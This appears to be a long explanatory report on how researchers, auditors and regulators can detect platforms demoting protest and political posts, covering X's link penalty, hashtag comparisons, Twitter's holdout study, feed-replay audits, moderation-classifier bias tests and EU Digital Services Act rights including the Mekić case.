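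For an account with 10,000 followers, these medians correspond to 2,460 views for a post about the war with no link and 330 for one that links to a news story. In the election data, the figures are 560 and 120. The reported penalty for linking to news is about eightfold in the war data and fourfold in the election data. It did not vary consistently with the news source's political leaning or reliability.

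These ratios probably overstate the effect of a link on any given post, because accounts that post many links differ from other accounts. One of them published 38 posts a day, 97.5 percent of them with links, and its followers may well have stopped reading them. Comparing posts with and without links from the same account would remove the differences between accounts. The researchers also tested millions of posts as if they were independent, so their tiny p-values are no stronger evidence than the pooled ones from TikTok.

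Other evidence supports the finding, though. PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged in 2024 that posts with links got less reach. In July 2026, when the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising links, Musk replied, "We haven't for over a year."

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, denies that X reduces the reach of posts because they contain links. In October 2025 he said that people open the link and forget to like or reply to the post, according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026). PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) describes how this could reduce a post's reach without a rule against links. The code that X released in January 2026 predicted 19 kinds of reaction, but not clicks on outside links. A post that sent readers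 to another website got no credit for those clicks and lost the likes those readers might have left. Posts with links could therefore do badly even if X has no link penalty.

A newer test could not settle the matter because it measured engagement rather than reach. In April 2026, Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Journalism Lab collected the latest 200 posts from each of 18 large accounts and added up their likes, comments and reposts. Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026) presented the results as showing that X punishes accounts that post links. But under Bier's explanation, those posts would also get fewer likes and replies, even if just as many people saw them. A comparison between publishers also has only 18 observations, one per account, despite the 3,600 posts.

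### How a neutral rule can burden protesters

A link penalty that ignores which side a post takes can still affect political groups unequally, as can Instagram's limit on political recommendations. Protest organisers often need links, for example to a route map, a legal-aid page, a sign-up form or a video on another site, whereas a ministry can usually put its whole message in the post.

Suppose 60 percent of an organiser's posts contain links, compared with 10 percent of a ministry's, and a link cuts a post's views to a quarter. If all the posts would otherwise have done equally well, the averages are:

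Organiser: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 of normal reach

Ministry: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 of normal reach

The organiser loses 45 percent of its views and the ministry 7.5 percent. Comparing the two accounts overall would suggest political bias, but comparing only their posts with links would show none. Both results are correct, because the first comparison measures the burden on the organiser and the second tests whether X treats the organiser's links worse than the ministry's.

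The penalty also affects posts that help people leave the platform. An organiser who fears demotion on X might invite followers to a group on another app, but the invitation usually needs a link. Many users learned to put the link in the first reply instead, which is a small obstacle because some readers will never open the replies.

X's ranking does not necessarily work against activists overall. *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (Price, 2026) describes an experiment in which the algorithmic feed showed people more activist content and less from news organisations. A short, angry post without a link may reach many people in such a feed, even if a post with directions to the march does not.

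### Communities and individual accounts on X

Galeazzi and colleagues also sorted accounts by opinion, based on which well-known accounts each one reposted or replied to. For this comparison, they averaged each account's scores before comparing the sides, which avoids the worst of the pooling problem. They found little difference between the sides.

| Ordinary accounts | Median score |
|---|---|
| Supported military aid to Ukraine | 0.118 |
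| Opposed military aid to Ukraine | 0.136 |
| Supported Trump | 0.049 |
| Opposed Trump | 0.048 |

Accounts with low reach also did not cluster. An account's score had almost no relation to the scores of the people who reposted or replied to it. This makes a penalty on a whole political community unlikely, at least if the community is large.

The results by subject are less reassuring. Among posts about the war, news had the highest median score, 0.143, about twice the lowest, 0.072, which was for criticism of US military support for Ukraine. The researchers considered the scores close together and saw no sign that the platform had demoted any subject. Readers may have preferred news to argument, but the data can't distinguish that from a modest demotion of criticism.

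The largest gaps were between individual accounts. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median score of 0.084, about twelve times the 0.007 of the Russian state broadcaster RT. People who saw the two outlets' posts were about equally likely to repost them. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Twitter had reduced RT's visibility. They are probably right, since Twitter had announced in 2020 that it would stop recommending state-affiliated media. But RT had been gaining followers for more than a decade, and many of them may have stopped using the site. The Kyiv Independent was barely a year old when the data began, so its followers were new and presumably interested in the war.

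Trump's median score was 0.132 and Kamala Harris's was 0.030, although people who saw Harris's posts were more likely to repost them. The researchers suggest that X's algorithm may have favoured Trump. More people who didn't follow Trump may also have looked for his posts, or other accounts and news sites may have sent readers to them. Because the comparison covers only two accounts, even a large sample of posts and a tiny p-value can show only that Trump's posts got more views per follower than Harris's, not that X treats Republicans better than Democrats.

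### Counting hashtags

Some comparisons have no independent unit. The best-known example is NCRI's 2023 comparison of Instagram and TikTok, which covered 60 hashtags. NCRI borrowed the method from TikTok, which had used hashtag counts that November to defend itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias.

| Subject | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
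| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

For pop culture the ratio was about 2. NCRI saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted posts to suit the Chinese government.

These totals count posts, so a thousand users with one post each look the same as one user with a thousand posts. Related hashtags such as #freetibet and #freetibetnow often appear on the same posts, so their totals aren't separate evidence. Without independent observations, nobody can calculate how much the ratios would vary by chance.

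The ratios seem to vary a lot even among ordinary hashtags. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* points out that NCRI's general political hashtags had ratios from 0.6 for #Trump2024 to 19.4 for #Potus. If #Potus can reach 19.4 when China has no interest in hiding it, a ratio of 11.1 for Uyghurs is less remarkable than it first appears.

Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, also objected that NCRI compared all the posts ever published, although Instagram dates from 2010 and TikTok's international version from 2017. Instagram therefore had seven more years to collect posts about Tibet, and its users are older and may care more about the subject. Matzko notes that American searches for Tibet jumped in April 2008 and December 2016, before TikTok's international launch. The first jump is irrelevant, because Instagram did not exist in 2008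 either.

Instagram's greater age probably doesn't explain the whole Tibet ratio. If Instagram gained two Tibet posts for each one on TikTok during the six years when both existed, its users would have had to post about Tibet around 15 times as often before 2017 as afterwards to reach the overall ratio of 37.7 to 1. India's 2020 ban on TikTok may account for some of the rest, since the Dalai Lama and many Tibetan exiles live there.

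NCRI's strangest result was that three hashtags supporting Kashmir had 229 million posts on TikTok and about 370,000 on Instagram. NCRI doubted that this could happen without TikTok's knowledge and consent. Reason magazine suggested that someone might have used bots to flood TikTok with the hashtags. Post counts can't show which explanation is right or whether anyone watched the videos.

That last problem affects the whole report, because a demoted post still counts towards the hashtag's total. The method is better suited to detecting mass deletion, or a lack of interest among users, than demotion. A Canadian member of parliament defended the report by pointing out that NCRI had used TikTok's own method (openparliament.ca). That is a fair reply to TikTok, but it means the company's defence was weak too.

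Comparing several platforms can at least show whether a gap is unusual. The journalist Drew Harwell said in WNYC Studios' *News and Views of War Through the Lens of TikTok* that #freePalestine had about 40 times as many posts as #standwithIsrael on Facebook and 26 times as many on Instagram. A large gap on TikTok was therefore not evidence that it had treated the hashtags differently from its American rivals.

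*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*, the later study that searched TikTok from new accounts, calls the 2023 report preliminary. Outsiders can no longer easily repeat the 2023 analysis. According to the Daily Herald, TikTok restricted its hashtag search tool to the top 100 hashtags in each industry, saying that people had misused it to draw inaccurate conclusions. Harwell (2024) reported in *TikTok removes feature that critics used to study Israel-Gaza war videos* that TikTok also stopped showing each hashtag's total views, which had provided at least an imprecise measure of viewing.

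### A checklist for a sound comparison

1. Choose the unit before collecting anything. To test how a platform treats two groups of accounts, give each account one number. To test how it treats calls to protest, compare them with other posts from the same accounts, and still count the accounts as the independent observations.
2. Pick the accounts without looking at their reach. Include small accounts as well as famous ones, and add a group that never posts about politics, so that demotion of both sides would show.
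3. Record every post's views at the same age, such as 48 hours. Keep the hourly readings to see when a post stalled, but don't count them as extra evidence.
4. Match the sides on followers, language, country, format and use of links. Dividing views by followers is not enough.
5. Decide what size of cut would matter, and work out how many accounts it would take to detect it. If the answer is 240 on each side and only 12 are available, a finding of "no difference" will mean very little.
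6. Shuffle the side labels at random a few thousand times and repeat the test. If it raises a false alarm much more than 5 percent of the time, the method is faulty.
7. Write down the main analysis in advance, then publish the other reasonable versions too. Give both the mean and the median, and state the gap in views with its range of uncertainty.
8. To find out whether the platform caused a gap, use matched posts from controlled accounts or, if the company cooperates, a randomised test on the platform itself.

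## Measuring demotion from a platform's own records

An outside investigator can see which posts did well but has to infer what the platform did to the rest. Because the company's software selected every post in every feed, an auditor can recalculate those feeds without a particular demotion and count the views the demoted posts lost, if the company keeps the right records. Internal records can also reveal causes that are almost invisible from outside, such as a filter that discards a post before ranking or a phone call from a ministry that preceded a new rule.

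### What belongs in a demotion log

The audit starts with a demotion log, in which the platform records every reduction in visibility as it happens. This is an invented entry:

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Video 8841, posted at 14:02 | Finding comparable posts |
| Lever | Score multiplier of 0.5 | Recalculating the post's rank |
| Cause | Incitement classifier, version 12 | Testing the same version again |
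| Classifier score | 0.57, with a threshold of 0.50 | Finding posts that only just crossed the threshold |
| Start and end | 14:05 to 09:30 the next day | Counting only the views lost in that period |
| Countries | One country | Finding local cuts that worldwide view counts would hide |
| Government request | Phone call from a ministry, 13:40 | Separating state pressure from company policy |

The log has to record score changes as well as labels. In X's August code, some replies could get a ranking score of zero without any label, so a log built from labels would miss them. The field for government requests is the easiest to leave blank, so auditors should compare it with the company's correspondence and records of who changed each rule.

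### Replaying a feed

The auditor also needs a random sample of the occasions when users opened their feeds. For each one, the platform stores the candidate posts, their scores, the filters and multipliers it applied, and how far the user scrolled. The auditor then replays the ranking:

1. Run the stored ranking unchanged and check that it produces the feed the user saw. If it doesn't, the records are incomplete.
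2. Switch off one demotion and sort the posts again.
3. Count a post as seen if it now falls within the part of the feed the user scrolled through.
4. Add up the views and calculate the loss:

Loss = 1 − (actual views ÷ predicted views without the demotion)

In the earlier example, a multiplier pushed the protest video from 5th place to 180th, and the user looked at only 30 posts. The replay moves the video back to 5th and adds one view. It also moves the post that was 30th down to 31st, where the user would not have seen it, so the auditor should record which posts lose views as well as which gain them.

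A post that a filter removed before ranking has no stored score. To replay the filter's decision, an auditor needs the version of the model then in use and the user data it relied on. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) points out that companies often don't keep old versions of their recommendation systems. Unless the platform saves them, an auditor who arrives six months after a protest may be unable to replay the decision.

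Replay also depends on the assumption that people respond to an item in the same way whichever system chose to show it. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on evaluating advertising systems, lists this assumption among its limitations. It is fairly safe for counting the posts that appeared on the screen, but less safe for predicting how long people would have stayed, because someone who saw five protest videos in a row might have closed the app.

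### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor takes a month of posts about a fuel-price protest and matches each one with a civic post, such as an announcement of a charity run or a council meeting. The paired posts share a language, format and time of day, and their authors have similar audiences. The auditor doesn't match on classifier scores or earlier penalties, because the platform may have demoted the protest posts through them, and matching on them would hide the effect.

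| | Predicted views without demotion | Actual views | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest posts | 10 million | 8 million | 20% |
| Matched civic posts | 10 million | 9.5 million | 5% |

Demotion reduces views of the protest posts by 15 percentage points more than views of the civic posts. To find the cause, the auditor switches off one component at a time and replays the feeds. Without the incitement classifier, the remaining demotions reduce views of protest posts by 7 percent and views of civic posts by 4 percent. The gap falls to 3 points, so the classifier accounts for 12 of the original 15.

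Removing components one at a time can mislead an auditor when two of them catch the same posts. Suppose a spam filter and the incitement classifier both exclude most of the protest posts. Switching off either one lowers the excess only from 15 points to 14, because the other still excludes those posts, but switching off both lowers it to 2. The auditor can instead average each component's effect over the two possible orders of removal, which gives its Shapley value. Here each component lowers the excess by 1 point if removed first and by 12 if removed second, so its Shapley value is 6.5 points.

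Even if a platform demotes protest posts far more often than other posts, that doesn't prove the classifier was wrong, since more of the protest posts may have incited violence. Human reviewers should read a random sample of demoted posts, mixed with posts that weren't demoted, without knowing which were demoted. If 90 of 100 demoted protest posts broke no rule, the classifier is at fault, but if 90 incited violence, most of the difference reflects what people posted. Evidence that the platform meant to suppress protest has to come from elsewhere, such as messages between the people who set the threshold.

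### Why replay underestimates the loss

Replay uses feeds that people actually opened, so it doesn't capture how demotion changes who shares a post and therefore whose feeds it could enter later. In the earlier example of a call to protest, a 25 percent cut at each step after the first 100 viewers reduced the total audience from 1,000 to about 308, a loss of 69 percent.

A replay would give a much smaller estimate of the loss. Of the 308 viewers, 208 came from sharing. Restoring the missing quarter at each step raises that number to 277 (208 ÷ 0.75), for a predicted audience of 377. The calculated loss is 1 − 308 ÷ 377, or 18 percent. The replay adds the people who would have seen the post directly, but not those they would have shared it with.

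To measure that later sharing, the platform should randomly choose whole towns or groups of connected users, switch off the demotion for them, and compare them with similar groups where it stays on. If the platform instead chose 1 percent of users individually, nearly all their friends would still have the demotion switched on, and most of the lost sharing would not return. Each town would count as roughly one observation, so the test would need many towns. Switching off a safety classifier could also spread real incitement, so the platform should lift the demotion only for posts that human reviewers have cleared.

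A platform might instead switch off the demotion for randomly chosen posts. But posts compete for the same places in a feed, so raising some lowers others. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this problem on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video service. They assigned half of the promoted videos to a new algorithm, and those videos received 56 percent of the views. Simply comparing the two halves would suggest that the algorithm increased views by 27 percent (56 ÷ 44), although the number of promotional slots had not changed.

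To get a reliable answer, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate groups, one using only the new algorithm, one using only the old, and one running the ordinary test. For one outcome, the ordinary test showed a significant benefit from the new algorithm, while comparing the two single-algorithm groups showed significant harm. The drawbacks of this design are that each group has fewer videos to choose from and needs its own running version of the platform.

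Shared learning can also distort the comparison, because a ranker usually learns from everyone and behaviour in the holdout group can change what other users see. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that this makes the measured difference too small. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) proposes checking for this by ranking both groups' items with the same algorithm. If random assignment made the groups alike but their rankings now differ, the experiment has probably changed the data the algorithm uses.

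### Twitter's holdout experiment

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological feed as a holdout. This group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4 percent of users who had the ranked feed. The researchers, who included Twitter staff, counted a tweet as seen when at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

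They measured amplification as follows:

Amplification = (chance of seeing the tweets in the ranked feed ÷ chance in the chronological feed) − 1

Between April and August 2020, the study applied this measure to tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. The ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour.

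Whether these figures count as evidence of demotion depends on the baseline. The ranked feed increased the reach of both Canadian parties, so compared with a chronological feed it demoted neither. But if it had amplified the Liberals as much as the Conservatives, the Liberals' tweets would have reached almost 1.9 times as many people in the ranked group (2.67 ÷ 1.43). A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter's chronological feed, which was also more vulnerable to spam.

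When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be right because politicians' audiences overlap. Two politicians who each reach 100 people give their party an audience of 200 if no one is in both audiences, but only 100 if the audiences are identical.

The comparison most relevant to dissent, between governing parties and their opponents, showed no consistent pattern across countries. That is mildly reassuring, but elected politicians with established audiences are a poor proxy for people organising a march.

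Another limitation, which matters more for protest, is that the experiment measured the effect of the ranked feed but not of the "visibility filtering" labels that later became controversial. Twitter applied its restrictions on spam, violence and misleading posts to both groups. If a label halved a tweet's reach in each group, from 200 and 100 people to 100 and 50, the amplification would stay at 100 percent. To measure the effect of the labels, a platform would need a separate holdout for each one.

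The estimates of the ranked feed's effect are probably too low, because users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and shared. Twitter also used the experiment's results to improve its ranker, so the ranking being tested changed over the years.

### Testing classifiers with paired posts

Once a replay suggests that a classifier caused the demotion, the auditor can test it with pairs of posts that differ in one respect. One post might read "Meet outside the town hall at six to support the police bill" and the other "Meet outside the town hall at six to oppose the police bill". If the "oppose" version consistently scores higher for incitement in pairs like this, opposition itself is raising the score. Other pairs can change the cause, the country or the politician while keeping the call to gather the same.

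Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services by replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority in almost 35,000 sentences and comparing the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher for hate, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Shapley values to help trace mistakes to particular words, and found that identity words such as "gay" and "jews" often caused false alarms. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, which opposes hateful remarks and often quotes them. A protester who repeats an official's insult in order to condemn it could be flagged for the same reason.

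The anti-government and pro-government posts being compared have to match closely in wording. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language-model classifiers and found that most differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentences were the same for every group. The remaining gap came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. A protest audit could be misleading in a similar way if its anti-government posts were angrier than its pro-government ones.

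Auditors also need error rates for each language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, and hateful sentences with no slurs or open insults. These are some results for PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation model:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
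|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard was close to guessing in Hindi and flagged less of everything, so Hindi speakers appear to get the best treatment of the three groups if only false alarms are counted. The sentences were deliberately difficult, and PolyGuard is designed to check requests to chatbots, so these aren't error rates for any social network. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds moderation systems.

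Small tests can make a system look less accurate in some languages than in others when it isn't. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a 10 percent error rate in all of ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would still show, on average, a 9.2-point gap between the best and worst languages. An auditor needs about 200 examples per language to detect that a system does 10 points worse in one of them, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

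*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about women, found that results for a whole language can still hide differences between dialects. It also found that models with similar overall scores made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussions of modesty, while smaller specialised models could miss sexism expressed as advice or praise. BSR suspected that Meta's Arabic classifiers were less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and a single score for Arabic could not have shown whether they were.

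### Political bias in language-model moderators

Companies increasingly use large language models to judge posts, and the instructions they give these models can change the results. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models judge posts while adopting the views of invented people with strong political opinions. On a general hate-speech test, this barely affected the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, which went from 78.0 to 78.3 percent. It had a large effect on how often the model judged posts about political groups to be hateful:

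| Group the post was about | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Each persona was stricter about posts aimed at its own side. A company is unlikely to tell its moderator to think like a partisan, and newer models may respond differently. But the experiment shows that a model can score well on accuracy and still have a political slant, and that a few lines of instructions can cause that slant. The demotion log should therefore include the model's name and its exact instructions, which X left out of its published code.

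### Finding demotion that no one programmed

Switching off rules and classifiers won't reveal a demotion that the ranker has learned from users' behaviour. Paired posts can help if the ranker uses text or images, but they help less if it relies mainly on who has watched or dismissed a post, because changing the wording then has little direct effect on the ranking.

The auditor can instead compare the ranker's predictions with what people do. Suppose the ranker predicts that 0.2 percent of strangers will mark a protest video "not interested", which is enough to keep it out of most feeds. The platform then shows the video to 100,000 randomly chosen strangers, and 100 of them dismiss it, half the predicted 200. The prediction was too high, and the video lost views because of it. The platform must choose the viewers at random because the ranker normally shows protest videos only to people it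 predicts will like them.

If 200 people do dismiss the video, the prediction was accurate. The ranker has still reduced the video's reach, but because of viewers' preferences. The test can't answer the policy question of whether a platform should let those preferences decide how far news of a protest spreads. The auditor can, however, find out whose behaviour led the ranker to predict dismissals. For example, retraining a copy of the ranker without an organised group's reports would show how much those reports had lowered the video's score.

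Researchers may also be able to look for political concepts inside the ranker. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by US politicians to find a pattern of activity in a language model that separated Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the pattern changed what the model wrote. An auditor could try removing a "protest" pattern from a ranker to see whether protest videos rise. But Tam studied text generation, and a ranker may not represent protest as such a distinct pattern. Removing it might also change the scores of videos showing concerts and football crowds, so the auditor would have to check those too.

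Athey and colleagues suggest a simpler addition to the records. Each time the system shows an item, it would also log one it could have shown instead, and the probability of choosing each. They designed the method to study how features of content affect users, but the same records would show how often a ranker picks a festival video over a protest video for the same viewer. The method requires some randomness in the selection, so it wouldn't work on a ranker that always picks the highest-scoring item.

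### Checking that the records are true

A company could falsify the log to hide a demotion, or make honest mistakes in keeping it. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, reviewed the first independent audits of large platforms under European law and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They warn that auditors may end up checking a platform against its own inaccurate information. TikTok, for example, gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never commented.

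The most practical way to check the log for missing demotions is to publish test posts without telling the company which they are. Outside observers record which ones disappear from search or recommendations, and the auditor looks for those posts in the log. If the company leaves out 5 percent of its demotions at random, a set of 60 demoted test posts has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is missing from the log (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A company that hides only politically embarrassing demotions would be harder to catch, so the test should include realistic protest posts and real posts from volunteers.

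The platform can make the log tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. Each day, software computes a short code, or hash, from the log, and changing even one character of the log would change the hash. Each hash also incorporates the previous day's, and an outside body keeps copies of them all. If someone later deletes an entry, the log's hashes will no longer match those copies. This method reveals changes to recorded entries, but it can't show that an entry was true or that the platform recorded everything it should have.

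A company can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the model it claims to have run. It first publishes a hash of the model. For a given decision, it then proves that this exact model gave the recorded score for the recorded input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the model. Generating these proofs for a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the auditor would request them only for a random sample of decisions, chosen after the company had fixed its log. The proofs don't establish whether the model is fair or whether the app showed the feed that the model produced, which is another reason to use test posts.

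Published code is a weaker check, because a company can run different code or leave important parts out of the release. Twitter's 2023 release contained flags that identified Democrats, Republicans and Elon Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think Twitter probably used these for testing and monitoring. Reading the code could not show how often Musk's account appeared in people's feeds. In the researchers' politically balanced sample of 376 people, his account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

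### Making the audit safe

Someone has to decide which posts count as dissent, and a company or government could choose a definition that gives the answer it wants. Huszár and colleagues found that their results for news outlets depended partly on which of two lists of media bias they used. Auditors should publish their definition before they see any results, repeat the analysis with other reasonable definitions, and have people with different politics label the posts without knowing which ones the platform demoted.

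Careless labelling can also hide demotion. In the invented audit, protest posts lost 20 percent of their views and civic posts lost 5 percent. If a fifth of the posts in each group were mislabelled and belonged in the other, the measured losses would be 17 and 8 percent, and the excess would shrink from 15 percentage points to 9.

A more serious danger is that the audit creates a list of dissidents. A file linking protest posts to their authors and viewers would be very useful to a hostile government. The platform should label a random sample of posts instead of profiling people, and store the labels separately from names. Auditors can run their calculations on the company's secure computers and take away only totals, leaving out small groups and adding a little random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was included. The company should delete the detailed feed records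 on a fixed date. It can keep the hashes if it added random data to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a post and check whether it was there.

These safeguards may not be enough in a country where police can force a company to hand over its data. There, it may be safer to store the sample abroad or not to label the posts at all.

Detailed records could also help spammers learn how to avoid detection. Auditors need the exact thresholds and instructions, but the public doesn't. A platform can tell authors which form of demotion it applied to their posts and publish the totals after a delay, while keeping the current thresholds confidential. It should have to explain each omission to the auditor, since a company could use the risk of spam as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

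An audit can use a sample of feeds if storing and replaying all of them would cost too much. In the invented audit, a 1 percent sample would contain about 80,000 views of protest posts. The auditor should choose the sample, so that the company can't leave out the difficult days, and should take extra records around elections and large demonstrations. Direct access would also make testing faster. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to commercial services, and some of their tests took two weeks of continuous requests. One service accepted only one query per second, a limit a platform wouldn't face if it ran the same tests on its own computers.

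## Legal rights to notice, data and independent audit

Outsiders' access to a company's demotion records depends largely on where they live. Users and researchers have the most rights in the European Union, under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

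| Part of the DSA | What it could reveal about a demoted protest post | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17: notice and reasons | That the platform demoted the post, and why, where and for how long | Covers only posts the platform considers illegal or against its rules |
| Article 27: ranking criteria | The main factors that decide what the feed shows | Describes the system, not what happened to one post |
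| Articles 34 and 35: risk assessment | Whether the company looked for harm to political expression, and what it changed | The company assesses itself |
| Article 37: yearly audit | Whether an outside firm found that the company met its duties | The company pays the auditor |
| Article 40: data access | The reach of comparable posts and, for some researchers, internal records | Slow, and tied to research on risks within the EU |

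### When a platform has to give reasons

Article 17 requires a platform to tell the author when it restricts a post's visibility, including by demoting it. The notice must state the rule or law the platform relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. An organiser who received one would know that the platform had restricted the post, but not how many viewers the post lost or whether the platform treated similar posts the same way.

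The duty to explain applies only if the platform acted because it considered the post illegal or in breach of its terms, so it doesn't cover ordinary ranking. If a model ranks a protest video 180th because it predicts that strangers will dismiss it, the platform doesn't owe the author an explanation.

Instagram's limit on recommending political posts is harder to classify. Meta could argue that a post can be ineligible for recommendation without breaking a rule. A user could reply that a published standard for recommendations is itself a rule. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 that included its demotion of political content. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on that point.

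The same investigation did produce a settlement about complaints. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box for their argument and can attach up to three files. This won't help users who don't know that Meta demoted their post.

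### The Mekić judgment

The first known court ruling on Article 17 and shadow banning concerned Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam with more than 20,000 followers on X. In October 2023, he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Two days later, other users told him they could no longer find his account. X's software had linked the post to child sexual exploitation, and X had then removed his account from search suggestions, removed his posts from search results, and stopped showing them to people who didn't follow him.

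Mekić wrote to X several times and received a form reply. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction but had broken no rule. He sued the company without a lawyer, using a European small claims procedure.

X argued that Article 17 covers only restrictions on specific posts, and that X had restricted a whole account. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account also hides its posts. X also said it could not send the notices Article 17 requires at its scale. The judge replied that the law places greater obligations on large platforms.

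The sums involved in the case were too small to persuade a company to notify millions of people. The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from the missing notice. He won $1.87 for breach of contract, which was the part of his subscription fee that covered the time he was restricted. The court also ordered X to provide a working point of contact or pay €100 a day.

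Mekić could prove his case because anyone can search for a name. Leerssen points out that subtler demotion, especially in recommendations, is much harder for a user to prove. If X had halved the scores of his posts, his readers would probably not have noticed, and he would have had little evidence to show a judge. A platform that ignores Article 17 is therefore least likely to get caught when it uses the methods that users most need to be told about.

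Mekić also used data protection law, which lets Europeans ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. A court ordered X to hand over its internal moderation notes on his account, but X blacked out large parts as trade secrets. The Amsterdam appeal judges read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions, including those covering content labels and spam-filter labels, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). They let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because spammers could use the times to learn how fast X's systems respond.

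This may be the closest an ordinary user can get to a demotion log for their own account. But the notes show only the day of a restriction, so the user can't distinguish a label that X applied at noon from an outage that began at two. One person's notes also contain no comparison posts, so a protest group would need many members to request theirs.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that Article 17 makes platforms explain their decisions to trolls and in effect outlaws secret bans on malicious users. Losing secret bans is a real drawback, as Reddit's use of them against spammers shows. The DSA waives the notice requirement only for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which leaves out other kinds of abuse. Leerssen agrees that notices could help some people evade moderation, but considers the worry mostly theoretical while platforms so often fail to send them. The ruling on the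 moderation notes suggests a workable compromise, in which a company may withhold a detail if it can explain what harm disclosure would do.

### What platforms tell the public database

Large platforms must also send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024.

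Demotion has its own category in the database, but platforms did not use the categories consistently. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube mostly reported removals. X and Pinterest most often described their visibility restrictions as "other", which could mean demotion or almost any other restriction.

X's entries were the least believable. It classified every post it acted on as illegal, and 99.8 percent of them as synthetic media, such as images made by AI. It also reported that it acted on every post the day it was published and never used automation. Yet X restricted Mekić's account during the same 100 days, and told him that automated systems impose such restrictions. Either X filed no statement about him, or it filed one that was wrong about automation.

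Other platforms had smaller inconsistencies. Facebook stated in its transparency report that software had removed 46.7 million items without human involvement, 94 percent of the total, but none of its statements in the database described a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 131 million statements, in which Kaushal and colleagues concluded that the database's reliance on self-reported data limits what researchers can learn from it.

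Even accurate entries could not show that a platform demoted some posts more than comparable ones. The database lists only posts that platforms restricted, and it contains no view counts. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional language field, so nobody could use these records to compare the treatment of Arabic and Hebrew posts. These figures come from the database's first months, and the Commission has since revised the form, so they are better evidence of early reporting failures than of what platforms report now.

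### Ranking criteria and a second feed

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most to their recommendations, and why. An organiser might learn that a feed favours posts people are likely to reply to. That description could apply to a fair or an unfair ranking system, and it is far less detailed than the weights X has published.

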